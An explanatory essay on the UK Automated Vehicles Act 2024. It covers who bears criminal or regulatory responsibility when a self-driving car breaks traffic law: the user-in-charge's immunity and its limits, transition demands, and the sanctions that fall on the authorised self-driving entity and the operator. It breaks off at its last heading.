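# The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and criminal responsibility for self-driving cars

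## Why a car without a driver is a problem for criminal law

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the UK Parliament passed in May 2024, sets the rules under which cars may drive themselves on the roads of England, Wales and Scotland. It also determines who is legally responsible when a car that nobody is driving does something the law forbids drivers to do. Its main change is to move responsibility for the driving from the person in the front seat to a company, which is accountable to a regulator. The Act is based on a long review by two public bodies that recommend law reforms: the Law Commission, which covers England and Wales, and its Scottish counterpart, the Scottish Law Commission. Most of it is not yet in force.

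Suppose a car is driving itself at 37 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit while the woman in the driving seat reads. She did not choose the speed and does not know about it. Perhaps the software misread a sign or relied on an outdated map. If she had been driving, she would have committed an offence, and a speed camera reading would have been most of the case against her. With the car driving itself, it is hard to identify anyone who has committed an offence under ordinary driving law. A machine's inability to have a guilty mind explains little of this difficulty.

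### Offences that need a driver

Many crimes require a mental element, which lawyers call *mens rea*, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by honest mistake has not stolen it, because theft requires dishonesty. A few traffic offences also depend on the driver's state of mind. A driver who fails to stop after an accident has a defence if she did not know it had happened.

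Speeding, by contrast, is a strict liability offence, which a person commits by doing the prohibited thing, whatever she knew or intended. A driver is guilty even if her speedometer was faulty or she sincerely believed that the limit was higher. The offence is still hard to apply to a self-driving car, even though a prosecutor has no state of mind to prove. Under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, it is committed by a person who *drives* a motor vehicle too fast, and the woman with the book is not obviously driving.

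Careless and dangerous driving, the main offences in the Road Traffic Act 1988 for bad driving, rest on an objective standard. Driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. It is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. The court need not find that the accused meant any harm or noticed any risk, so a learner doing her best can be guilty. A court could apply the same standard to a machine's driving, for example by asking whether a careful driver would have taken a bend at that speed. But it would have nobody to convict, because only a person who drives can commit these offences.

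A prosecutor might argue that the woman was the driver because she switched on the self-driving feature. In *R v MacDonagh* (1974), which concerned a man pushing his car, the Court of Appeal tied driving to the use of the driver's controls to direct the vehicle's movement, and switching on the feature is arguably a use of the controls. The argument is easy with cruise control, because the person still steers and watches the road. It weakens as the system takes over more of the task, and the point at which it would fail is unclear. Accepting it would also be unattractive, because the woman would be convicted for a speed chosen by a system whose maker had told her she could ignore the road. The engineers who wrote the software are no easier to treat as drivers, since they were not in the car and did not direct its movement on that street. Some traffic offences, such as driving without insurance,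 apply to people who "use" a vehicle or "cause or permit" its use, but Parliament did not define speeding, careless driving or dangerous driving that way.

A *mens rea gap* arises when a machine causes a harm that would be a crime if a person caused it, but no person has the fault the crime requires. Speeding requires no fault, so the car at 37 mph is not strictly an example. The obstacle there is the lack of a driver, which in road traffic law is often a bigger problem than the lack of a guilty mind. The gap in its strict sense arises with more serious crimes. If the car kills a pedestrian, the offence of causing death by dangerous driving does not apply because there is no driver. Gross negligence manslaughter, in England and Wales, does not require a driver, but it does require a person whose own breach of duty was bad enough to be criminal. In a large engineering organisation, where hundreds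 of people each made a small and defensible decision, there may be no such person.

Parliament can deal with the lack of a driver by naming somebody to answer for the driving. The lack of a guilty mind needs a different remedy, unless Parliament is willing to convict people who did nothing blameworthy.

### The review and the three legal actors

In 2018 the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law. According to the summary of their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), they published three consultation papers between November 2018 and December 2020, received 404 written responses to them and held more than 350 meetings. The report, published on 26 January 2022, made 75 recommendations. The Commissions recommended a new Act because they reasoned that a human driver could no longer be "the principal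 focus of accountability" for road safety. The bill that followed received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024.

The Commissions proposed three new legal actors, and Parliament adopted them all. The *user-in-charge* is the person in the vehicle who is in position to control it but is not controlling it while an authorised feature drives. This person is broadly immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. The *authorised self-driving entity* (ASDE) is the company, typically the manufacturer or developer, responsible for ensuring that an authorised vehicle continues to pass the legal test of self-driving. The *no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator* is the licensed organisation that oversees journeys without a user-in-charge, when everyone on board is a passenger. People injured by a self-driving car can claim under a different statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires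 the insurer to compensate them directly without proof that anyone was at fault.

Under the scheme, then, the woman with the book has committed no offence, and the regulator takes up the car's speed of 37 mph with the company. This is true only if the law counts her car as self-driving.

### The self-driving test

Under section 1 of the Act a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if two things are true of it. Someone must have designed or adapted it "with the intention" that one of its features will let it travel autonomously. And it must be "capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally". Each of the adverbs has its own definition:

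- A vehicle travels *autonomously* if its equipment, and no individual, controls its motion, and if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".
- It does so *safely* if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard".
- It does so *legally* if it travels "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", a traffic infraction being, roughly, anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control.

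The assessment depends on place and circumstances. A car might pass on motorways in dry weather but fail in central Leeds. The authorisation (the government's decision that the vehicle passes) must specify where and when each feature qualifies.

The test requires only an "acceptably" low risk of breaking the speed limit, so a vehicle can pass it, keep its authorisation and still sometimes do 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. Authorisation therefore cannot close the gap in criminal responsibility by itself. It determines which vehicles somebody other than the person in the seat will have to answer for.

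The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission regarded the acceptable level of safety as a political question and left it to ministers. Everyone who responded on the point wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers, but they disagreed about how much safer. Some thought a margin of 5% to 10% would be enough, since it would save lives at once and the technology would go on improving. Others doubted that the public would tolerate a machine that killed someone in the way a bad driver does, even if automated vehicles were safer on average, or asked why the comparison should include old cars without modern safety aids. Groups such as cyclists and horse riders worried that total casualties might fall while their own risk rose.

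Section 2 of the Act requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles and have particular regard to it when judging whether a vehicle can travel safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better with them than without them. The first standard is very nearly the one courts use to judge careless driving, but a court applies it after the event to one person's driving on one occasion, while a minister applies it in advance to what may be a whole type of vehicle. A type can therefore meet the standard overall even if one of its cars does something that no careful driver would have done.

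### Why the Commissions wanted a sharp line

Driver assistance can already keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the human is still the driver and is fully responsible. The Commissions wanted a clear line between these systems and self-driving, largely because of what consultees called the "problem of passivity". Research on human attention shows that people find it harder to monitor a task than to do it, and that once they stop paying attention to the road, they have little ability to respond well to events. If the law let the car drive but blamed the human for missing its mistakes, it would punish people for failing at monitoring, which people do badly.

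For the same reason, the Commissions rejected several halfway positions, which expect the user to react to some events even without a demand from the vehicle. The engineering body SAE International suggests that she should react to "evident failures" such as a burst tyre. German law expects a reaction to "obvious circumstances", and French law to emergency vehicles. The Commissions thought this was too much to ask of someone who has been told that she need not pay attention. Even alert drivers often fail to regain control after a tyre bursts, and a person who is deaf or playing loud music may never hear a siren. In the Commissions' view, a feature is self-driving only if it is safe enough when the human responds to nothing but a *transition demand*, which is the vehicle's demand that she take control within a set time.

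I find that reasoning hard to fault as far as it goes, but the legal line it draws doesn't change how people pay attention on either side of it.

Two cars with identical software might both be doing 37 mph in that street, one authorised and the other not. The person reading in the authorised car is immune, while the person reading in the other is speeding and very probably driving carelessly, even though her mind wandered for the same reason. The Commissions accepted that driver assistance may be "possibly very good" and still leave the driver responsible for everything.

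### The position in December 2026

Ministers bring the Act into force in stages. The commencement details below come from the official text, current to 12 June 2026, and no later commencement order had been found by early December.

| Provisions of the Act | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Authorising vehicles, licensing operators, regulating companies | Not in force |
| Part 2, sections 46 to 54 | The user-in-charge's immunity; new offences of vehicle use | Not in force |
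| Part 2, sections 55 and 56 | Existing offences of tampering and fitting unsuitable parts, now covering software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Part 3 | Police powers and incident inspectors | Not in force |
| Part 4 | Limits on marketing | Section 78 in force for specified purposes only |
| Part 5 | Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |

The marketing rules will take effect next. Regulations reserving certain terms for authorised vehicles come into force on 7 January 2027, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

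Authorisation is further off. Section 2(10) bars the Secretary of State from authorising any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has effect, which requires the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The UK government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm CMS counts ten principles in the draft, and a ministerial statement groups the behaviour they describe under five themes: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. In the accompanying press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), the government promised a higher standard than that of the average human driver. That fits the wording of section 2, which refers to careful and competent drivers, since the average also includes people who drive drunk or exhausted.

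The consultation closed on 9 September. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a sound foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). By early December there was no sign of a government response or of a final statement before Parliament. No vehicle can be authorised without that statement, so Great Britain has no authorised automated vehicles and nobody there is yet a user-in-charge.

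On 3 September 2026, Wayve (2026), a British developer of driving software, and the ride-hailing company Uber launched what Wayve's press release calls "supervised autonomous rides" in London, using electric Ford Mustangs. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Every car carries a licensed private hire driver. A photograph with the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows one of them with his hands ready to intervene.

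Under section 1, a vehicle does not travel autonomously while somebody monitors it in order to step in at once, so "supervised autonomous" is a contradiction. The immunity would not apply anyway, because it protects only the user-in-charge of an authorised vehicle, these vehicles have no authorisation, and the sections that create the immunity are not in force. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. If a Wayve car does 37 mph in a 30 mph zone, the driver is the person to prosecute. The driver has to watch a machine that usually gets it right, a task the Commissions thought people do badly, although a trained professional may manage it better than a commuter would.

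Operators can also use the permit scheme in Part 5, which since 15 May has allowed passenger trials with nobody in the driving seat, but Popa found that by 4 September no operator had completed even the first stage in London. TfL must consent to any permit for a taxi-like service there, and when the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) appeared in October, TfL had given no date for its guidance on consent. A permit exempts a service from taxi, private hire and bus legislation but leaves the driving offences unchanged. If a permit holder's empty car sped before the rest of the Act was in force, a court would have to look for a driver under the old law, perhaps among the company's remote staff, and might well not find one.

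## The user-in-charge: what the immunity covers and when it ends

Suppose ministers have brought Part 2 of the Act into force and authorised a car, and the woman with the book is travelling in it at 37 mph. Whether she has committed an offence depends first on whether she is a user-in-charge. Under section 46, she is one if the car is authorised with a feature for use with a user-in-charge, that feature is engaged, and she is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so.

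The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission suggested that a person standing in sight of the car might also qualify as a user-in-charge. They dropped the idea after consultees objected, since someone who has got out may well turn away and leave. The Commissions also wanted the Act to define a feature as still "engaged" after it had broken down, which would protect the user of a car running out of control down a hill. Under section 52, each vehicle's authorisation instead determines when a feature is engaged, so the moment when protection starts or stops may differ between models.

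Under section 47, a user-in-charge who meets the conditions does not commit any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". This immunity covers speeding, running a red light and the use of signals and lighting, and section 52 extends it to conduct that incurs a penalty charge. The Commissions had considered listing which offences fall inside and outside the immunity. Parliament used only the short phrase and gave ministers a power, in section 50, to clarify how older traffic laws apply. Where ministers have not used that power, the courts will have to decide how those laws apply, as the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) accept.

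The immunity clearly covers the most serious driving offences. A new section 3B of the Road Traffic Act 1988 applies it to every offence in sections 1 to 3A of that Act, including dangerous driving, careless driving and causing death by either. It also covers causing death while disqualified or uninsured, which depends on the driver's status rather than on how the car is driven. So if a car kills a pedestrian while driving itself, a disqualified user is guilty of driving while disqualified but not of causing the death.

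### What the user still has to do

She is guilty of driving while disqualified because section 49 treats the user-in-charge, for the purposes of any enactment, as the driver of the vehicle and as driving it. But the law applies to her only as it would to a driver who acted as she did, and it does not treat the vehicle's behaviour as hers unless she in fact brought it about. She is therefore treated as a driver who is sitting in the car with a book. If she is also drunk, she is a drunk driver, however well the car performs, because the immunity in section 47 does not cover "the condition or qualifications of the driver". The Commissions had recommended new offences for unfit or unqualified users, but section 49 achieves much the same result by applying existing ones.

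The user also keeps the duties to insure the vehicle, keep it roadworthy, secure its load and see that children wear seatbelts. Some everyday events divide between her and the car, mostly along lines that the Commissions drew:

| Event | Covered by the immunity | Still the user's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Entering a bus lane or turning the wrong way into a one-way street | Paying tolls and congestion charges |
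| Coming to rest | Stopping in a bad place while she stays in the car | Leaving the car where it should not be |
| After a collision | Stopping | Exchanging details and reporting to the police |

A driver who did not know of a collision also has a defence to failing to report it, though under *Harding v Price* (1948) the driver must prove that ignorance. The defence will matter more often to a user-in-charge, who is allowed not to watch the road while the car drives itself.

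A user-in-charge takes less legal risk by reading a book than by using a phone. The Commissions wanted the ban on handheld phones to continue for users-in-charge, and would have allowed built-in screens only if they switched off when the car issues a demand to take over. The Department for Transport confirms that phone use remains prohibited and adds that the user must be awake. Part 2 contains no offence of sleeping, but the Commissions expected ministers to create one by regulation.

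The user-in-charge's most serious exposure comes from the state of the car when she sets off. Suppose she ties a ladder loosely to the roof and engages the feature on a motorway, where the ladder flies off and kills a motorcyclist. In *R v Crossman* (1986), a driver whose badly secured load fell and killed a pedestrian was guilty of what is now causing death by dangerous driving. That offence is no longer available against a user-in-charge, and when the Law Commissions reported, the general offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition carried a maximum of a £2,500 fine and three penalty points. The Commissions wanted an offence closer in seriousness to the one in *Crossman*, and Parliament agreed.

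Under the new section 3C of the Road Traffic Act, a user-in-charge commits an offence if it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user, at the moment the feature was engaged, that the vehicle's state made it dangerous to use in that way. If a ladder was obviously and dangerously loose at that moment, for example, the user is guilty even if she did not notice it, but she is not guilty if a strap that was sound at the start snaps an hour later. The maximum sentence is two years' imprisonment. Section 3D raises it to five years if the dangerous state causes serious injury, and to life if it causes death.

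A missed software update is a harder case. Consultees told the Commissions that it was unrealistic to expect users to have the skills to judge the roadworthiness of such complex vehicles. The word "obvious" in section 3C gives users some protection, but not all of the ordinary roadworthiness offences contain it.

### Tampering and lost authorisations

Section 48 removes the immunity if the feature is running outside its authorised locations and circumstances because the user deliberately interfered with the equipment, or because somebody else did and the user knew. In the Commissions' examples of tampering, a user puts a weight on the driving seat so that the car registers a person there, or blows a hairdryer on a temperature sensor so that a feature built to stay off in freezing weather will start.

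A user-in-charge who makes an honest mistake about the weather therefore keeps her immunity. When the Commissions reported, French law protected a driver only if she had engaged the system in line with its terms of use. The Commissions feared that under such a rule manufacturers would write ever longer lists of conditions, leaving users to judge whether the rain was moderate or heavy. They preferred a feature that would not start in conditions it could not handle.

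The exception is narrower than the one they proposed, which would also have ended the immunity of a user who deliberately made the system malfunction. Section 48 does not clearly cover a user who blocks a camera on a motorway where the feature is authorised, unless a clear camera is one of the circumstances the authorisation requires. She may still be guilty of another offence. In England and Wales it is already an offence to interfere with a vehicle in a way that obviously endangers road users, and a new section 22B of the Road Traffic Act sets a maximum sentence of 14 years if the interference causes an authorised vehicle to commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures someone.

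If the government suspended the car's authorisation last night and nobody has told her, she strictly fails the first condition of section 46, because she is no longer in an authorised vehicle. Section 51 still protects her if she could not reasonably be expected to know of the change and relied on the earlier authorisation. She would probably lose that protection if the dashboard had displayed a warning. Section 51 does not protect a buyer who wrongly believes that her driver assistance system is self-driving, because her car was never authorised.

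### Taking over from a car that has gone wrong

The Commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street. The user looks up, takes the wheel and cannot avoid a collision. Even if she hit nothing, she would be driving the wrong way, and without a special rule she would commit an offence as soon as she took the wheel.

The Commissions first proposed a defence if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". Three-quarters of the 71 respondents accepted the principle, but several thought the test too strict. The Bar Council pointed out that even a competent driver does not always drive equally well. Connected Places Catapult, a research body, observed that someone who glances up to find a crash imminent will grab the controls before she has re-engaged with the driving, and may do worse than a driver who had been watching all along. The Commissions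 therefore relaxed the test to whether her driving fell below the standard reasonably expected of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances.

Section 47(3) applies that standard differently. The user-in-charge stays immune if the offence results from something the vehicle did while she was its user-in-charge, and does not also result from poor driving on her part afterwards. The Commissions' defence would have failed if she drove badly at all, whereas under the Act her bad driving matters only if it contributed to the offence. She therefore keeps her immunity after a clumsy swerve that made no difference. The Department for Transport's summary of the provision still uses the discarded wording, saying it covers cases where careful driving "could not have avoided" the offence, but a court must apply the Act's own wording, which is more generous.

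The defence recommended in the report was broader than the Act's in one respect. It covered any driving offence "in the period immediately following a handover", whether or not the car had done anything wrong. Suppose the car hands over correctly at 40 mph and the limit drops to 30 two seconds later, before the user-in-charge has taken in the signs. The Commissions' wording would have let her argue that nobody could reasonably have done better. Under section 47(3) she has to trace the offence to something the vehicle did, and a proper handover is unlikely to qualify. Speeding is a strict liability offence, so she would probably be guilty.

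### Ignoring a transition demand

On a motorway, the car reaches roadworks that its self-driving feature cannot handle. It flashes a warning, sounds an alarm, shakes the seat and gives the user-in-charge ten seconds to take control. She finishes reading her page instead, and the car slows and stops in the middle lane with its hazard lights on.

The Commissions would have made her "criminally liable for anything that the vehicle does" after the transition period. In this case they had in mind the offence of stopping unnecessarily in a live motorway lane, and perhaps careless or even dangerous driving. They did not want ignoring the demand to be an offence in itself, so she would not have committed one if the car had parked itself legally at the roadside.

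Under section 48(1) of the Act, the immunity ends once the car has issued a transition demand in accordance with its authorisation requirements and the transition period has expired. Section 7 says those requirements must aim to ensure that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand. They must also aim to ensure that the period is long enough to prepare to take control and then take it, that the car drives safely and legally in the meantime, and that a further alert marks the end of the period. If the requirements include shaking the seat and the seat does not shake, the demand does not meet them and the user-in-charge keeps the immunity.

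Section 48(2) then restores some of the protection. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and she remains immune if the offence results from a breach of that requirement. Oddly, this leaves her more exposed when the car works as designed than when it fails. If the authorisation permits a controlled stop in lane, which was the minimum the Commissions expected, a car that makes one has not breached the requirement, so section 48(2) does not protect her. She is immune if the car veers into the barrier instead.

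Losing the immunity does not make her guilty, because the prosecution still has to prove an offence. Under section 49(2)(b), she is treated as a driver who read through an alarm, but the stop is attributed to her only if she in fact brought it about. A prosecutor could argue that she did, since the car stopped only because she failed to take over. She could reply that the software braked and chose the lane. Careless driving would be easier to prove, because the charge could rest on her own inattention. Speeding would be the hardest, because it is difficult to see how she brought about a speed that she neither set nor knew of. The Commissions' rule would have made her liable in all these cases. In its notes, the Department for Transport still describes her as "responsible for the outcome" of not taking back control, but the notes are not part of the Act and Parliament has not endorsed them.

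A user who complies with a transition demand could also lose the immunity. Suppose the car issues the demand in the one-way street, she takes control within six seconds, and she is still facing the wrong way at the fifteenth second. Section 48(1) removes the immunity for acts after the transition period ends, and it makes no exception for someone who has already taken control. On a literal reading, she would lose the protection of section 47(3). A court would probably try to avoid that reading, since it would punish her for complying with the demand.

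### Ten seconds

All of this assumes that a user who was allowed to be inattentive a moment ago can fairly be held responsible again once the transition period ends. The Commissions defended this assumption by distinguishing monitoring from receptivity. People notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without listening for it, and a user can notice a transition demand in the same way. That seems right about noticing the demand, but a user who has noticed it does not yet know what the traffic around her is doing.

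The ten-second figure is the minimum set by a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. At 70 mph a car covers a little over 300 metres in that time. The Commissions reported that reviews of the research suggest ten seconds "may be adequate", though the evidence for that is not firm. A review by the transport research company TRL, which the Commissions quoted in 2021, found a range of takeover times and no single accepted one. The time varied with the traffic, the design of the warning, what the person had been doing, and their age, experience and skill. Some consultees doubted that taking over on the move could ever be safe without a much longer warning, because disengaged people tire and people who seldom drive lose the skill. Others wanted shorter periods in emergencies, when the user would most need the time.

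The Commissions declined to set a length for the transition period and left the company to show that its period was long enough, using data on how often users fail to take over. Section 7 sets no length either. The government was still gathering evidence on users-in-charge and transition demands in December 2025, when the Department for Transport published *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* that the department raised the possibility of a minimum interval. According to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*, the department planned to consult again on a drafted framework in the second half of 2026.

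The fairness of the scheme therefore depends heavily on the length of the transition period, which nobody has yet set. An average response time would be a poor guide. If most people need eight seconds to regain awareness of the road and a few need twenty, a ten-second period makes those few criminally responsible before they are ready, and section 48(1) has no exception for a user who was trying to take control. Section 7 requires, so far as ministers consider it reasonably practicable, a period long enough for "the user-in-charge" to take control, which a regulator could read as covering slow users as well as typical ones.

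### Sirens, road signs and obvious danger

The German and French rules that the Commissions rejected required more of the user between transition demands. Under the German law of the time, the driver could turn her attention away but had to stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, ready to perceive. Members of the Bundesrat, the upper house, gave important road signs and bad weather as examples of the "obvious circumstances" in which she had to take over. Under the French rule, the driver had to respond to a police officer's order to stop as well as to emergency vehicles, and had to be able to take over immediately.

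The Commissions objected that a sign or a siren could be difficult to notice. They also suspected that such lists would be based on the systems' limitations rather than on what an inattentive person could do. A manufacturer whose software failed to detect ambulances could then leave the user to take the blame. Under the British scheme, a feature that cannot cope with sirens must recognise this and issue a transition demand. The user should still react to a fire inside the car, but the Commissions did not regard that as part of driving.

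The British rule has a drawback. If a user sees the car heading for a cyclist, has time to brake and does nothing, she appears to commit no driving offence, because none of the exceptions in section 48 applies to her. A duty to act on dangers that users actually notice would make her liable without requiring anyone to keep watch. But it would also give users a reason not to look up, and courts would have to work out what a user who was reading had seen.

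### Sudden illness

A user who has a stroke cannot respond to a transition demand. The Commissions found that the general law usually reaches the right result for drivers in this position, but that the rules it relies on are unsatisfactory. In England and Wales, the defence of automatism covers involuntary acts with an external cause, while an internal cause may lead to a verdict of insanity. A diabetic who lost control after taking insulin without eating could therefore plead automatism (*R v Quick*, 1973), but one who lost control because he had not taken his insulin had to rely on insanity (*R v Hennessy*, 1989). The Commissions left this problem to a wider reform of the criminal law.

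The Law Commissions were more concerned about Scotland, where binding authority confines automatism to external causes, which excludes a heart attack, and no general reform was under way. They recommended a specific Scottish defence for a user whose ability to resume driving was seriously impaired by a sudden medical condition that she neither caused nor could reasonably have anticipated, but Part 2 of the Act contains no such defence. A Scottish user who falls unconscious during the transition period can still argue under section 49(2)(b) that she did not bring about what the car did next. Otherwise, she depends largely on prosecutors, who in practice tend not to insist on the distinction between internal and external causes.

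### Who has to prove it

In most criminal cases the prosecution must prove everything, but under section 51(2) a person who relies on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that section 48(1) does not apply, meaning that no valid transition demand had expired. The ordinary standard when an accused person must prove something is the balance of probabilities. If she relies on section 48(2), because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, she need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Section 51 does not require her to disprove tampering or bad driving after a takeover, which suggests that the prosecution must prove them.

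A speed camera photograph may therefore be enough to convict the woman at 37 mph unless she can show that the feature was engaged when the photograph was taken. Her own word is weak evidence, and a passenger may not have noticed. The car's log is the obvious proof. In *Automated Vehicles Act*, an article for the law firm Shoosmiths, Gardner expects data on transition demands and response times to help determine whether the immunity applies.

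When the Commissions reported, the United Nations rules on lane keeping required a car to record the date and time of each activation, deactivation and transition demand, but not its location. The Commissions recommended adding location, which 67 of the 85 consultees who answered supported. Without it, a difference of a few seconds between the car's clock and the camera's could leave a user-in-charge accused of speeding unable to show whether she or the car was driving. She will also usually have to get the log from the company, which has to answer to the regulator for the speed if the log shows that the car was driving itself.

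## How the company answers for the way the car drives

A car cannot commit an offence, so section 44 of the Act creates a separate category, the *traffic infraction*. The regulator asks whether, if a person had been in control of the car, that person would have committed an offence or anyone would have become liable to a road traffic penalty charge. If so, and if an authorised feature was engaged at the time, the car has committed a traffic infraction. The company responsible for the car can then face sanctions, even though nobody has committed a crime.

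### The imaginary driver

Some offences depend on what the driver was thinking, but the imaginary driver has no thoughts. Section 44(3) therefore requires the regulator to assume that "nothing can be proved" about this driver's mental state. The Department for Transport calls the subsection self-explanatory in its notes, which is true for most everyday offences.

| What the car does | The human offence | What a prosecutor must prove about the driver's mind | Traffic infraction? |
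|---|---|---|---|
| Does 37 mph in a 30 mph zone | Speeding | Nothing | Yes |
| Crosses a red light | Disobeying a traffic signal | Nothing | Yes |
| Takes a bend faster than a careful driver would | Careless driving | Nothing | Yes |
| Overtakes just before the brow of a hill | Dangerous driving | Nothing, if a careful driver would have seen the danger | Yes |
| Stops and blocks a junction | Wilful obstruction of the highway (England and Wales) | That the driver acted wilfully | No |

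Even the car at the junction may have committed an infraction, because a separate regulation forbids causing an unnecessary obstruction and does not mention wilfulness. Murder and criminal damage do not count as infractions, since both require a guilty state of mind, but causing death by dangerous driving does. A car that kills a pedestrian by driving far below the standard of a careful driver has therefore committed an infraction that corresponds to an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, yet the available sanctions are the same as for speeding.

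The assumption can also work against the company. Because nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver, the company presumably cannot show that she was unaware of a collision. If a car clips a cyclist's handlebar, detects no contact and drives on, it has probably committed an infraction, even though a human driver who had not noticed the collision would have been acquitted. That seems the better result, because a regulator should be told about a car that cannot detect when it has hit someone.

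Careless and dangerous driving are more complicated than the table shows. A court judging a human driver considers what a careful driver could be expected to know and anything the accused is shown to have known. Suppose the car's radar picks up a child behind a parked van, where no human could have seen her, and the car does not slow down. A human driver who knew about the child and did not slow down would be driving carelessly. Section 44(3) seems to prevent the regulator from attributing that knowledge to the imaginary driver, so the car would only have to meet the standard of a driver with ordinary eyesight. The regulator could reply that a radar log is a fact about the vehicle and not a mental state, and the Act does not settle the point.

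### The company and the operator

Section 6 requires ministers to ensure that every authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) at all times. So far as they consider it reasonably practicable, they must also ensure that this company has "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test, and that it is competent, of good repute and financially sound. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport says that an ASDE will need enough money to respond to the regulator, pay any penalties and update the software throughout the vehicle's life, so a young company may have to show that it can support a car for longer than the company has existed.

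An ASDE does not necessarily breach its general responsibility when its car breaks the speed limit once, because the car may still pass the self-driving test. But sections 34 to 36 allow the regulator to act on the infraction itself, which in effect makes the company strictly liable, though outside the criminal law. The regulator does not have to find that anyone at the company was careless, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it took every reasonable precaution.

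Journeys without a user-in-charge involve a second organisation, the no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator. Section 12 lets ministers license these operators, which take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Department compares them to bus operators, which track, maintain and insure their vehicles. A NUIC operator may also employ remote assistants, who could identify an object that the software cannot classify or suggest a route around it. The Department thinks that this help should not be safety-critical and that the software should keep final responsibility for the driving.

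The licensing rules do not exist yet. In its call for evidence, the government asked how many vehicles one remote assistant should support, what training and working hours the job requires, and which functions an operator may contract out. It also asked when, if ever, remote staff should drive the car, for example to move a broken-down vehicle to the roadside. It has promised an integrated scheme for companies that are both ASDE and operator.

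When the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) and the operator are separate companies, the ASDE can face a notice or penalty for an infraction unless it appears to the Secretary of State that the operator "wholly caused" it by failing to meet a licensing requirement. The operator is responsible only for its own failures to meet requirements, not for the infraction itself.

Suppose an operator skips a brake inspection and an empty car slides through a red light. If the worn brakes were the only cause, the regulator can pursue only the operator. If the software should also have detected the weak braking and slowed down earlier, the operator did not wholly cause the infraction, and the regulator can pursue both the operator and the ASDE. The exception covers only infractions caused wholly by the operator, so if a vandal turns a road sign around and the car obeys it, the ASDE is still answerable,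 though a regulator would probably be lenient.

### What the regulator can do

The Department expects the regulator to begin with advice, warnings and discussion, and to turn to formal sanctions if those are not enough.

A *compliance notice* is the mildest of these. It requires the company to take specified steps to make similar infractions less likely across all the authorised vehicles it is responsible for. A notice about a faulty map can lead to a correction in every car that uses the map, whereas a speeding fine affects at most one driver's behaviour.

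If an infraction has caused other road users "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance", the regulator can issue a *redress notice*, which requires the company to put things right or pay compensation. Anyone awarded money under the notice can recover it as a civil debt. Annoyance is a low threshold, but a car that does 37 mph on an empty street probably doesn't meet it.

A *monetary penalty* goes to the government. Section 36 requires ministers to set a maximum by regulations, and the call for evidence described three models from other laws:

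- a share of turnover, such as the 10% in the Gas Act 1986
- a fixed sum, such as the £2 million in the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006
- the higher of the two, as in the Data Protection Act 2018, where the figures are 4% of worldwide turnover and £17.5 million

The choice matters most to small companies. Under the data protection formula, a manufacturer with £1 billion in turnover would face a maximum penalty of £40 million, while a start-up with £20 million could lose nearly all of its turnover. For a fixed limit, the Department offered respondents options from "up to £10m" to more than £25 million. By comparison, a human who speeds on an ordinary road faces a maximum fine of £1,000. Section 36 also allows ministers to count the turnover of connected businesses, so a large manufacturer could not reduce its maximum penalty by making a small subsidiary the ASDE.

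The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft says the government is still drafting the regulations. The Department also commissioned Ipsos' *Research on automated vehicles and sanctions systems*, a qualitative study of how other regulated sectors use sanctions to promote compliance. Ministers had not announced a maximum penalty by early December.

The regulator's strongest power is in section 8, which lets it vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's consent. A single traffic infraction is enough for it to do so. The "wholly caused" exception does not apply to this power, so the company could in principle lose its authorisation over an infraction that was entirely the operator's fault. The regulator can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion while it makes enquiries.

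The regulator can vary an authorisation precisely. It might, for example, bar the feature from 30 mph streets but still allow it on motorways. Suspension is much less selective, because one authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type. Owners could still drive their cars by hand, but all of them would lose the self-driving feature, perhaps because of something one car did. A regulator may hesitate to do that to thousands of blameless people, particularly if some rely on the feature because they drive badly or tire easily.

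### From the speed camera to the company

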